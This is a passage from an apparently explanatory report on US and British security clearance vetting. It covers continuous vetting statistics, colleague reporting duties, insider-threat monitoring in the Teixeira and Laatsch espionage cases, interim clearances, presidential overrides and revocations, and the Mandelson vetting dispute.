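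| DCSA's high-tier investigation | Fastest 90% | End of the quarter to March 2026 | 57 |
| The same | Fastest 90% | January–March 2026, later figure | 90 |
| The same | All | January–March 2026 | 108 |
| The same | Fastest 90% | April–June 2026 | 67 |
| The same | All | April–June 2026 | 82 |
| Whole Top Secret process, all agencies | Fastest 90% | January–March 2025 | 206 |
| The same | Fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 148 |
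| Whole Top Secret process, contractors | All | Reported September 2026 | 243 |

The 57-day figure seems to reflect an unusually good period. The council's next report gave 90 days for the same quarter, still counting only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, so the earlier figure probably described cases that closed in the last weeks of the quarter.

From April to June, the fastest nine tenths of cases averaged 67 days and all cases together averaged 82, so the slowest tenth averaged (82 − 0.9 × 67) / 0.1, or about 217 days. Some applicants thus waited seven months for an investigation alone.

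On the same measure, the whole process fell from 206 days to 148 in a year, still well above the council's target of 75. The contractors' figures suggest that adjudication takes the most time. Of their 243 days, starting the case takes 20, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. For Secret clearances, adjudication takes 117 days and the investigation 59. Faster investigations will not help these applicants much if their files wait for an adjudicator, even with software deciding the easiest cases. Investigators now also have to follow up alerts on people who already have clearances, which takes time from new cases.

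### Privacy, errors and people who leave no record

Cleared employees agree to these checks when they sign the releases that go with their questionnaire, though anyone who refuses will lose the job. This seems fair for someone who can read the names of foreign agents. It is harder to defend for the low-risk staff due to join from 2027, since most of them could do little harm and an employer has less reason to know about their debts. The collected data is also a target for theft. The files stolen in 2015 showed each person's record at one point in time, but a breach of a continuous system could also reveal who had fallen into debt last month, which a foreign recruiter would want to know.

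The records contain mistakes. In 2006 the Attorney General reported that about half of the FBI's criminal records lacked the final outcome, so an arrest could appear without the acquittal. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission found that about one consumer in twenty had a credit report error serious enough to worsen the terms of a loan. Both findings are old, and the records may have improved. Under the old system a mistake could hurt someone with a Secret clearance once in ten years, but now it can set off an alert at any time.

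Validation should catch most cases of mistaken identity. An employee who loses her clearance over a wrong record has a right to reply, although GAO found in 2014 that some employees might not receive the information behind the decision or learn that they could have a lawyer. Someone whose alert stays open has less protection. She may be unable to change jobs, but because the agency has not denied her anything, she has no statement of reasons to answer and cannot ask for a hearing. A deadline for resolving alerts, with a written explanation to the employee when DCSA misses it, would solve much of this problem with little harm to security.

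Earlier detection can help a great deal with some kinds of betrayal, and Aldrich Ames is the best example. Banks must report large cash transactions to the Treasury, and his banks reported deposits in October 1985 and February 1986, within a year of his first sale to the KGB. The CIA did not look at the reports for years. A system that searched Treasury data every day would have flagged the deposits while most of his years as a spy were still ahead, although he might have deflected suspicion by saying, as he later did, that his wife's family was rich.

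Alerts, like failed polygraph tests, are still very weak evidence of spying because spies are so rare. There are 50,000 alerts a quarter, or 200,000 a year. If ten undiscovered spies each set off one alert a year, one alert in 20,000 would concern a spy, and to the analyst it would look like thousands of other alerts about unpaid loans. Continuous vetting is much better at finding people whose lives have become unstable, such as Alexis, whose case did much to bring the program about.

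A spy who acts out of conviction may set off no alert. Ana Montes spied for Cuba without pay, so she had no unexplained money, and she had no arrests or large debts. Jack Teixeira began posting classified documents online in 2022, after the Defense Department had announced that all its clearance holders were enrolled in continuous vetting. He posted them to a private chat group, so they would not have appeared in any database the software searches.

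## Reports by colleagues and monitoring at work

Official databases record arrests and debts, but they would not reveal a technician who spends his shifts reading intelligence unrelated to his job. A coworker might notice him, or software that records activity on classified computers might detect him, so agencies rely on both.

### The duty to report

ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) requires everyone with a clearance or a sensitive post to report certain events in their own lives and certain conduct by others, and the list grows with the person's access. All of them need approval for private foreign travel, with a few exceptions, and must report close ties with foreigners and any contact with a foreign intelligence service. People with Secret access must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, and approaches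 from anyone seeking classified information, including journalists. People with Top Secret access must report all of this plus foreign bank accounts and property, marriage, a new live-in partner, and any windfall of $10,000 or more.

Dana Keller, the radar engineer, would therefore have to report a $12,000 inheritance. She would not have to report an unpaid loan until it was four months overdue, and DCSA's software might have detected the missed payment three months earlier. Her own report still matters, because adjudicators give credit for candour.

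The directive lists eight kinds of conduct that people must report about one another. Six are resisting security rules, unexplained wealth or heavy debt, alcohol abuse, drug misuse, crime, and misuse of government property or computers. The seventh is a suspected mental health problem, if there is reason to believe it could affect the person's ability to protect secrets. The eighth is very broad and covers any activity that raises doubt about the person's eligibility. In practice people use their own judgement about what to report, although they can lose their own clearance for not reporting.

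### Insider-threat offices

The order that President Obama signed in 2011, after Manning's disclosures, led each agency that handles classified information to set up an insider-threat office. Minimum standards followed in 2012, and defence contractors with clearances have had to run similar programmes since 2016. Analysts in these offices combine information that used to be kept separately, such as personnel files, security violations, badge records and computer logs.

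The logs come from user activity monitoring, software that records what an identifiable person does on a classified network. Under a 2014 directive for national security systems, agencies must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, read the content of emails and chats, and track a file after someone renames or moves it. They do not have to use all of these on everyone all the time. Usually the software applies rules, such as flagging anyone who prints 200 pages at night, and an analyst reviews the results.

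Good monitoring rules are difficult to write. A rule about printing would miss someone who copies documents by hand. A rule that flags people for reading outside their job requires an accurate description of each job, and it would also flag every analyst who had just taken on a new subject. Reading a document looks the same in the log whether the reader is curious, diligent or disloyal, so the reviewer often has to ask a supervisor.

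### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in 2019 and helped maintain computers for its 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod. His high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns and petrol bombs. Clearance investigators learned of this, but adjudicators still found him eligible for access to Top Secret and compartmented information in 2021. According to the Air Force Inspector General's report of December 2023, nobody told his unit about the concerns raised during his clearance process.

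He did not need to read intelligence to do his job, but he had an account on the Defense Department's Top Secret network and could search it. His unit also encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. The Inspector General thought the briefings gave them more information than they needed and made it harder to question anyone's need-to-know. On night shifts a few people, sometimes only one, looked after the building, and nobody kept track of what they printed.

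Teixeira began posting classified information to an online chat group in 2022. Members of his unit knew of as many as four incidents of suspicious behaviour, and prosecutors later published supervisors' notes on three of them.

| Date | What people in the unit saw | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2022 | He took notes on classified intelligence and put them in his pocket | Told him to stop taking notes, but did not check what he had written or whether he destroyed it |
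| Late October 2022 | He asked such specific questions at a briefing that he seemed still to be reading intelligence | Told him to stop his "deep dives" and offered him a chance to train for an intelligence job, which he declined |
| 30 January 2023 | He was reading intelligence unrelated to his duties on the Top Secret network | Wrote another note for the file |

Some colleagues knew of only one incident and had little reason for alarm. But the Inspector General found that three people knew more, understood their duty to report it, and deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. If any of the three had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*.

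The warnings may have made the leak worse. Teixeira's supervisors had let him know that people were watching him, but had left his access in place. A member of the chat group told the FBI that Teixeira had become worried about being caught copying text at work, so he began taking documents home and photographing them.

Neither the Guard nor the Defense Department caught Teixeira. Other users spread his photographs to larger sites, the *New York Times* reported the leak on 6 April 2023, and the FBI arrested him a week later. Logs of his activity on classified systems then helped confirm his identity, showing that he had searched classified reporting for the word "leak" on the day of the first news reports. The logs also covered months of reading outside his job, but no one had a reason to look at them. A Defense Department review that summer recommended a central office to oversee activity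 monitoring on its networks.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people. WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) describes penalties ranging from removal from a post to non-judicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a trial. The wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, lost his command. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts under the Espionage Act and received a 15-year prison sentence in November 2024. A court martial in 2025 added a dishonourable discharge for obstructing justice.

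### Why colleagues stay silent

Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies of the Defense Personnel Security Research Center studied this reluctance. In 2003 they found that employees were willing to report conduct that looked like a security breach, but hesitated to report drinking, debts or a failing marriage because they saw no clear link to spying. Employees also did not want to ruin someone's career over a suspicion, and did not know what would happen after they made a report.

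Amy Zegart's study of the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood in Texas describes similar pressures. Bunn and Sagan (2014) include her account in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a collection of lessons for managers of nuclear sites. Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at the base after years of telling colleagues and superiors that he thought suicide bombing could be justified. Removing an officer took a lot of paperwork, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. Some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Others knew that he would soon transfer to another base. His formal evaluations were all positive. When a counter-terrorism task force learned of his emails to an extremist preacher, an official relied on those evaluations and decided the emails were research.

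Fear of a supervisor only partly explains why workers fail to report colleagues. Sharif Mobley, a labourer at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and spoke to fellow union members about a coming holy war. None of them seems to have reported it, though the rules required them to. He was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

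A colleague who assumes that a single odd act is harmless will nearly always be right. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97 per cent of the culprits had drawn attention at work beforehand. But the study covered only saboteurs, so it does not show how many harmless employees had behaved in the same way.

Whether a report is worth making therefore depends partly on what happens to the person reported. The earlier formula for refusing a clearance, p > C / (C + H), also applies to reporting, with p as the chance that the colleague is a threat, H as the harm he could do and C as the cost of wrongly reporting him. With the same figures as before, $500 million of harm and a lost career worth $200,000, the threshold is again one in 2,500. If a report leads only to a conversation and a few weeks of narrower access, costing $5,000, the threshold falls to one in 100,000.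 People deciding whether to report also tend to give H too little weight, because the harm would fall on strangers, while a wrong report would hurt someone they know.

In 2005 the same research centre produced a short list of serious behaviours, such as trying to get classified information without a need for it, and the Defense Department adopted the list. A short list is easier to apply than the broadest item in ODNI's directive, which covers any activity that raises doubt about someone's eligibility. It probably also helps to tell people what happened to their reports, and to let them speak to someone outside their chain of command. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from interviews and focus groups, not from trials that counted reports before and after a change. Punishing people who stayed silent may help too, but the Air Force did so only because the leak was famous.

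### The other lessons from past failures

Most of Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons warn managers against comfortable assumptions. The Fort Hood and Mobley cases illustrate the third, that managers should not assume people will read warning signs correctly.

Their first lesson is that no organisation should assume it is immune to insider threats. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's compound. She refused because removing people from one community would have contradicted her claim to be secular, and two of her Sikh guards killed her that October. The case shows that guards can be insider threats, but it does not justify screening by religion. Religion was a poor guide to any one guard's loyalty, and a rule based on it would have repeated the mistake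 that officials made with gay employees.

Background checks cannot prevent all insider crime, because people change after hiring and honest people can act under threat. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where it took two managers to open the vault. They held members of both managers' families hostage and forced the two men to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

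Bunn and Sagan also warn against ruling out conspiracies. About a tenth of the crimes in one set of insider cases they cite involved several insiders. In 1998, a group at a Russian weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of enriched uranium. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a plot by several insiders as highly credible.

Managers also should not trust any single device. Researchers tested 120 kinds of tamper-evident seal, which are supposed to show whether anyone has opened a container, and defeated every one, in about five minutes on average.

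Devices also depend on the people who run them. One Russian institute turned off its more sensitive radiation detector every Thursday because work next door set it off, so a staff member planning a theft would have known which day to choose. At the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee in 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut their way to a building full of bomb-grade uranium and hammered on its wall. A new alarm system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and guards had stopped checking them. Staff in an insider-threat office could also stop checking alerts if they receive too many.

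The remaining lessons are that insiders learn to get around security measures, staff do not always follow the rules, people can do harm without meaning to, and organisations should prepare to limit damage as well as prevent it. Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which security failed, so their guide cannot show how often colleagues' reports or good monitoring stopped someone.

### Nathan Laatsch and the cases of 2026

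Nathan Laatsch knew from his job how agencies look for insider threats. He joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019 as an information technology specialist, worked with its Insider Threat Division and held a Top Secret clearance. JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* adds that he had access to special access programmes.

In March 2025 the FBI received a tip that someone had offered classified information to a friendly foreign government, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. An FBI agent then wrote to Laatsch, posing as an official of that government. Over about three days in late April, Laatsch copied classified material onto a notepad at his desk and took the notes home. He typed them up and left them on a thumb drive in a park in northern Virginia. Townhall's *Ex-Defense Intelligence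 Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2026) quotes his message calling the contents "a decent sample size". He asked for citizenship of the foreign country and said he did not need money. In May he copied more material and hid the pages in his clothing. The FBI arrested him on 29 May.

He pleaded guilty in August 2026. Gokmen (2026) reports in *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info* that his sentencing is due on 27 January 2027 and that he faces up to life in prison. The plea agreement recommends between 11 and 18 years.

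Laatsch copied by hand, which leaves no record of printing or downloading. The logs would show only that he had opened certain documents, which someone with his access might do on an ordinary day. He did not need money, so a search of bank records would probably have found nothing. The tip concerned a message to an outside email account, so it most likely came from outside his office. This was one of the system's better results because the tip reached the FBI before he had handed over anything.

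Robert Hanssen, who worked in counterintelligence at the FBI, searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences should face the closest review. In an insider-threat office, that means logging the analysts' own searches and having another unit read the logs.

Two other cases had reached a plea or sentence by the summer of 2026. In one, John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser in 2018 and 2019, pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty* describes how he sent classified material to relatives from personal accounts, and how a hacker allegedly linked to Iran later broke into one of them. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that American intelligence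 had found the emails in material collected from a foreign spy service. Monitoring at work could not have detected messages he sent from his own accounts.

*Former Army colonel sentenced 24 months for unauthorized disclosure of classified information* (Brading, 2026) describes the case of Kevin Luke, a retired colonel who worked as a civilian for Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced in February. It is less clear what first led investigators to him.

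Public cases give a biased picture of insider-threat offices. When an office spots someone early, the agency can withdraw that person's access without a trial, and nobody outside hears of it. Agencies could correct this by publishing how many inquiries began with a colleague's report, how many began with monitoring logs, and how each kind ended.

### What heavy monitoring costs

Evidence on how monitoring affects staff comes mainly from ordinary workplaces. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples of electronically monitored workers and found no improvement in performance and a small increase in stress. Chase Thiel and colleagues (2022) found that monitored employees were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct, though the effect was weaker when they thought the monitoring was fair. Employers in these studies mostly wanted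 to measure productivity, so the results may not apply to people who accepted surveillance as a condition of handling secrets.

Resentment matters more in a security agency than in a warehouse, because the agency also needs its staff to report one another. Bunn and Sagan argue that disgruntled employees are more likely to become threats and less likely to report anything suspicious. In the sabotage study, 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan suggest inexpensive remedies: a complaints process that produces results, recognition for good work, and action against bullying managers. *Seven science-based commandments for understanding and countering insider threats*, a review of 35 years of research, likewise stresses human factors over purely technical approaches.

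Monitoring can also discourage legitimate complaints. In 2014 Senators Ron Wyden and Chuck Grassley asked the Director of National Intelligence how he would stop the system from exposing employees who took concerns to Congress or an inspector general. If employees think every message will be read, some will say nothing, and others may contact a journalist on a private phone.

Monitoring works better when it is narrow, such as logging bulk downloads and administrators' searches. Recording every keystroke of four million people would be very intrusive and would produce more alerts than analysts could handle. Keystroke recording is better reserved for people who have already given specific cause for concern.

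Some people respond by hiding illness. Charles Hoge and colleagues (2004) surveyed American soldiers and marines about mental health care around the time of their deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan. Among those who showed signs of a disorder, half thought seeking help would harm their careers. The survey did not ask about clearances, and there seems to be no good study of how many cleared people avoid treatment because of reporting rules.

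ODNI's directive gives clearance holders a reason to avoid treatment. Someone with a Secret clearance who drinks heavily doesn't have to report her own drinking, but she must report entering treatment. Adjudicators count completed treatment in her favour, but she has to trust them to do so before she seeks help. Meanwhile, her colleagues must report her drinking if they notice it. If voluntary treatment were dropped from the list, people could get help without having to report it, and agencies would still learn of the worst cases from arrests and colleagues.

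## Interim clearances and political overrides

Contractors' employees wait about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance, and their employers usually want them at work much sooner. Agencies therefore grant interim clearances, which give temporary eligibility after a few quick checks, before the full investigation is finished. Presidents can also grant or revoke access regardless of what investigators find.

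### The first checks

An official deciding on an interim clearance has to predict the result of an investigation that has barely begun. ClearanceJobs (2024) lists the evidence as the applicant's questionnaire, a fingerprint check, proof of citizenship and any relevant local records. Dana Keller, the radar engineer with the hospital bills, controls only the questionnaire, so she would be wise to explain in its comment boxes that her late husband's illness caused the debt. If the official declines her request, she gets no hearing, because the agency has not refused her a clearance, and she has to wait for the full investigation.

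The Defense Department has treated interim access as routine for contractors. Under the Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office's *Interim Clearances for Industrial Personnel Clearance Applicants*, officials considered every applicant for interim access and usually granted it within five days. The office's *Eligibility Determinations* (2012) gave two routes to an interim Top Secret clearance. Applicants who already had a Secret or Confidential clearance needed only a favourable review of the new request, while others had to wait for a search of federal records.

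Interim access cannot last more than a year without special approval, according to *Interim Security Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers. An interim Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, NATO classified information or communications security material, such as encryption keys. An interim Top Secret clearance covers all three, but only up to the Secret level. The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program has its own form of interim certification.

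An older rule, the Department of the Navy's *Temporary Access (Interim Clearance)*, calls temporary access "a risk assessment". The risk is that the quick checks find only what is on record or what the applicant admits. For example, the fingerprint check on Aaron Alexis showed his arrest but not that a gun was involved.

The same approach now extends to people who will not have access to classified information. The Performance Accountability Council wants agencies to make more use of "preliminary determinations", in which officials check the records most likely to reveal a problem and decide whether a new employee can start work. It planned to have its eVetting software handle some of these decisions by August 2026. ClearanceJobs reports that DCSA also told Congress in February that it was expanding the use of software to grant interim Secret clearances. The rules this software applies do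 not seem to be public.

When eVetting grants a final clearance, it uses the results of a complete investigation. Software that grants an interim clearance has only the first four checks, so a clean result is less informative. A person reading the same results would probably do little better, so the limited evidence is a bigger concern here than automation.

### How many interim holders are later refused

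The best figures date from 2017, when the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, told Congress that the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals had that year refused final clearances to 486 contractor employees who had received interim decisions between 2014 and 2016. Officials had denied interim access to 321 of them but granted it to the other 165, about a third, who were therefore eligible to see classified information while they waited.

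To turn this into a rate, one needs to know how many people got interim access. ClearanceJobs' *Defense Security Service Grilled on Interim Clearance Process* says that the agency made 200,000 interim decisions in three years, a total that includes refusals. ClearanceJobs elsewhere estimates that officials decline 20 to 30 per cent of requests. If they declined a quarter, the yearly figures would look roughly like this:

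| Interim decision | People a year | Refused a final clearance in 2017 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 50,000 | 165 | 1 in 300 |
| Declined | 16,700 | 321 | 1 in 50 |

People who failed the quick checks were about six times as likely to be refused in the end, so the checks pick out riskier applicants. Both refusal rates are probably too low, because the backlog of more than 700,000 cases meant many investigations had not finished, and people who changed jobs while waiting were no longer counted. The agency also withdrew 143 interim clearances after investigators found false answers or new problems. Even if all 143 withdrawals happened in a single year, only about one interim holder in 160 would have lost access or been refused.

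For comparison, Jones calculates in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* that Defense Department adjudicators denied or revoked eligibility in 0.22 per cent of the cases they closed in fiscal year 2021, or about one in 460. That total includes decisions about suitability and building passes, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but interim holders do not look much worse than everyone else. ClearanceJobs (2018) compared the 486 refusals with the 2.5 million investigations of that year, which makes the problem look far smaller than it was, because most of those investigations did not involve contractors' interim access.

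A refusal shows that an adjudicator had doubts about someone, not that the person misused their access. Nobody seems to have published a count of interim holders who misused theirs.

### Elected officials and the President's power

Some officials can see classified information without a clearance. The 1995 order on access to classified information excludes the President and Vice President from its definition of an employee, so no agency investigates them. If an agency could investigate a president and deny access, unelected subordinates could undo an election. Members of Congress also have access by virtue of their office, although agencies decide much of what they see, and their staff need clearances.

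The President can also overrule clearance decisions about other people. The clearance system rests mostly on executive orders, and the Supreme Court said in *Egan* that the power to control access to secrets comes from the President's role as commander in chief. Adjudicators grant or deny clearances under authority the President has delegated. Congress can set limits, as it did when it barred agencies from clearing current drug users, but it has left presidents wide discretion over their own staff.

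### Tricia Newbold's 25 cases

Tricia Newbold had worked in the Executive Office of the President for 18 years, under presidents of both parties, and managed its clearance decisions. In 2019 she told the House Oversight Committee that she and other career staff had denied clearances to 25 Trump administration officials, three of them "very senior". Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Says White House Overturned 25 Denied Security Clearances* (2019) reports that her superiors then overturned most of the decisions.

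Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and adviser, is the best-documented case of a clearance override in the Trump White House. *Trump Official Overruled Curb on Jared Kushner's Security Clearance* (Dobush, 2019) reports that two security specialists rejected his Top Secret application because the FBI's check had raised concerns about foreign influence, but their supervisor, Carl Kline, overruled them. The CIA still declined to give Kushner access to sensitive compartmented information.

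House Oversight Committee Republicans answered that Newbold mainly disagreed with her manager, Kline, who was entitled to reach a different view, and that she had no first-hand knowledge of what happened to a case after she had finished with it. Both points are fair. A supervisor who reviews a close case and disagrees is doing his job, and the public record does not show how many of the 25 cases were close. But only Kline could have explained his reasons, and the committee's chairman, Elijah Cummings, who announced a subpoena for him, said the White House had repeatedly refused to schedule his interview. The White House counsel had already rejected the committee's request for documents as "unprecedented and extraordinarily intrusive", according to Axios' *White House rejects request for documents on security clearance abuses* (2019).

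The *New York Times* reported in February 2019 that President Trump ordered his chief of staff, John Kelly, to give Kushner a clearance, and that Kelly recorded this in a memo. ABC News could not confirm the report. Trump had told the *Times* that he was never involved, and Ivanka Trump, Kushner's wife, said the same. If Trump did give the order, he had the authority to do so. But no one would take responsibility for the decision, so voters could not judge it.

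Interim access made matters worse in the same White House. ABC News reports that dozens of officials were still working on temporary clearances well into 2018. One was Rob Porter, the staff secretary, who handled the papers that reached the President's desk. Two former wives had told the FBI he had been violent towards them, which he denied. The FBI sent the White House its completed report in July 2017, but officials left his temporary access in place, and he stayed until the press published the allegations the following February.

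### The six-month list and Natalie Harp

In a memorandum signed on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump said a clearance backlog was keeping his staff from their work. He immediately granted interim Top Secret clearances, with access to compartmented information, for up to six months to everyone on a list drawn up by the White House counsel. People ordinarily have to pass quick checks before receiving an interim clearance, but these staff only had to be on the list.

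In August 2026 the news channel MS NOW reported that Natalie Harp, one of the President's closest aides, had declined several times over more than a year to start the normal security clearance process. Its two unnamed sources did not know why. Mediaite's *Trump Reportedly Had to Intervene After Natalie Harp Kept Declining* says that the White House counsel's office and security officials grew concerned and that Trump stepped in. Harp then filled in the forms and received a clearance. *Natalie Harp’s Cancer Story Doesn’t Add Up* (Shalev, 2026), a hostile newsletter piece, quotes the press secretary's reply that Harp "has a security clearance like everyone else". The reply is true of her current status but does not address whether she had earlier declined to start the process.

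It is not clear what Harp was allowed to see in the meantime. Homeland Security News Wire suggests she may have been on the January 2025 list, in which case her access should have lapsed by late July 2025 unless someone extended it. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in the George W. Bush White House, said that not every employee there needs the same clearance and that much of Harp's work may not involve secrets. But smallbite reports that he also said an aide who travels on Air Force One can overhear calls about military operations.

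An applicant takes three to ten days to fill in the questionnaire, so although the long wait for an investigation is a good reason to let someone start work early, it cannot explain why the questionnaire is missing.

### Clearances as punishment

On the day he signed the interim memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of John Bolton and of the former intelligence officials who signed a 2020 letter suggesting that stories about Hunter Biden's laptop had the marks of a Russian operation. Bolton later admitted keeping defence information, which revoking his clearance could not retrieve.

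A second order in March 2025 covered 15 named people and the rest of Joe Biden's family. The 15 included Biden, Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris, Liz Cheney and Antony Blinken, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Former officials often keep a clearance so that their successors can consult them, but most can do without it.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence employees and whistleblowers, needs a clearance to discuss some clients' cases with them. His clients include the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. He sued in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025) reports that in December Judge Amir Ali barred the government from applying the March order to him, writing that the case "involves the government's retribution against a lawyer". The ruling did not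 help the other 14 people, according to AP's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). The government restored Zaid's clearance while it appealed, but said that agencies might try to revoke it again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

Trump also issued orders against law firms that had hired his opponents or taken cases he disliked. The orders suspended their staff's clearances, limited their access to federal buildings and required government contractors to disclose any dealings with them. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that no earlier president had issued orders like these. Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey won in the district court. A fifth firm, Paul Weiss, settled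 by promising $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supports, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals against the four firms, then changed its mind a day later without saying why.

### What judges may review

The appeals court in Washington heard the law firms' case and Zaid's together on 14 May 2026. The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, told the three judges that courts may not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reports that he said this applied even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether courts could review a Democratic president's decision to revoke the clearance of every lawyer with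 a Republican client, and Kambli said they could not. Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* reports that he named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the remedies.

Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, argued that nobody in the government had ever decided whether Zaid is trustworthy, and he did not ask the court to decide it. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* quotes him as saying there had been no notice, investigation or interview. Normally an agency examines someone and may then bring the matter to the President, but here the President announced the result and told the agencies to carry it out. On this view, *Egan* protects a prediction about how a person will behave, so it does not apply if no one made a prediction.

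This line is sensible, but an official could get around it by following the procedure only in form. Kelli-Ann Reilly's lawsuit shows how. She worked at the FBI as a financial analyst for 26 years and, according to her complaint, had a spotless record until she told her supervisor that the 2020 election involved irregularities and that courts might overturn it. Within a month the bureau suspended her clearance, saying her views might leave her open to manipulation. Its security staff then investigated her and asked about her political opinions. In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida, Kyle Dudek, called the allegations "profoundly troubling" but dismissed the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026) recounts. Precedent in his circuit bars courts from reviewing even the first steps of a clearance inquiry.

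Reilly's politics were close to Trump's and Zaid's clients were Trump's critics, so a rule against judicial review can hurt people on either side. Reilly's case also shows why judges are wary of intervening. To determine whether the FBI acted from political bias, a court would have to ask whether the bureau's stated fear of manipulation was reasonable, a judgement that *Egan* leaves to the agency.

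In the law firms' case, the judges could rule more narrowly, leaving the clearance suspensions to the President but striking down the orders' limits on access to buildings and on contracts. The panel does not appear to have ruled on either appeal. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, said he could envision the administration taking the case to the Supreme Court, particularly if the panel splits.

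### Peter Mandelson's vetting

In a British case, the warning seems never to have reached the leader. In December 2024 Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government announced that Peter Mandelson, a former cabinet minister, would be ambassador in Washington. Most British ambassadors are career diplomats who already have developed vetting, the highest ordinary level of clearance. Olly Robbins, the Foreign Office's former top official, told Parliament that Mandelson did not have it. According to the Irish Examiner's *Key points*, the Cabinet Office suggested that he might not need vetting at all. Robbins said his department had to insist on it.

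UK Security Vetting (UKSV) finished its report in January 2025. Accounts of its conclusion differ. Robbins said he never saw the report and relied on an oral briefing, where he was told that the case was "borderline" and that the agency was leaning towards refusal. He said the agency had also accepted that the Foreign Office might grant clearance if it managed the risks. The BBC's *What we know about Mandelson's vetting and security clearance* reports that an email disclosed later recorded the recommendation that clearance "should not be granted". The Foreign Office told MPs in a letter that the agency rated the case a "high concern", according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026). The summary also says that officials granted the clearance after Robbins met Ian Collard on 29 January. Mandelson took up the post in February.

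Robbins denied that his department had overruled anyone, arguing that the Foreign Office makes its own assessment (Brecknell 2026, *Robbins*). He seems to be right about the rules, since the agency recommends and the department decides. Still, it is odd that the senior official involved in such a decision had not read the report. He also described "constant pressure" from the Prime Minister's private office, which he said was interested only in when the clearance would come through, never in whether it would.

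Starmer dismissed Mandelson in September 2025 over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In April 2026 the *Guardian* reported that the Foreign Office had acted against the agency's advice without telling Starmer, and he dismissed Robbins too, according to PoliticsHome. Robbins told MPs that the risks identified in the vetting did not concern Epstein.

The main mistake was probably announcing Mandelson's appointment before his clearance was decided. Once Washington and the press had his name, officials knew that refusing him clearance would embarrass the Prime Minister.

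### Choosing advisers and knowing the risks

The best argument for letting leaders choose their own advisers is that voters elect them partly to bring in new people. An adjudicator with the final say could keep out anyone whose views or friends looked strange to the security services, and the treatment of Oppenheimer shows that this danger is real.

A leader may also reasonably accept more risk than an adjudicator would, even when they agree on every fact about the person. The earlier formula put the threshold for refusing an engineer at a one in 2,500 chance of betrayal. If a president thinks that losing a particular adviser would cost the country $50 million, and the possible harm is the same, the threshold rises to one in 11.

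But the President still needs a good estimate of the risk, and he can't get one without an investigation. The former CIA official writing in Homeland Security News Wire distinguishes accepting a known risk from choosing not to find out what the risk is. The argument from elections supports only accepting a known risk. A president can read the investigators' report and still appoint the person.

The strongest objection to vetting political staff is that the files may leak. A president who distrusts the FBI might therefore see an investigator's file on his staff as a weapon. Details of Mandelson's vetting did reach the press, and Robbins warned that people will stop being frank with vetters if they expect leaks. However, a foreign service may already know about an aide's debts or business dealings, and it can exploit them most easily if the leader doesn't know about them.

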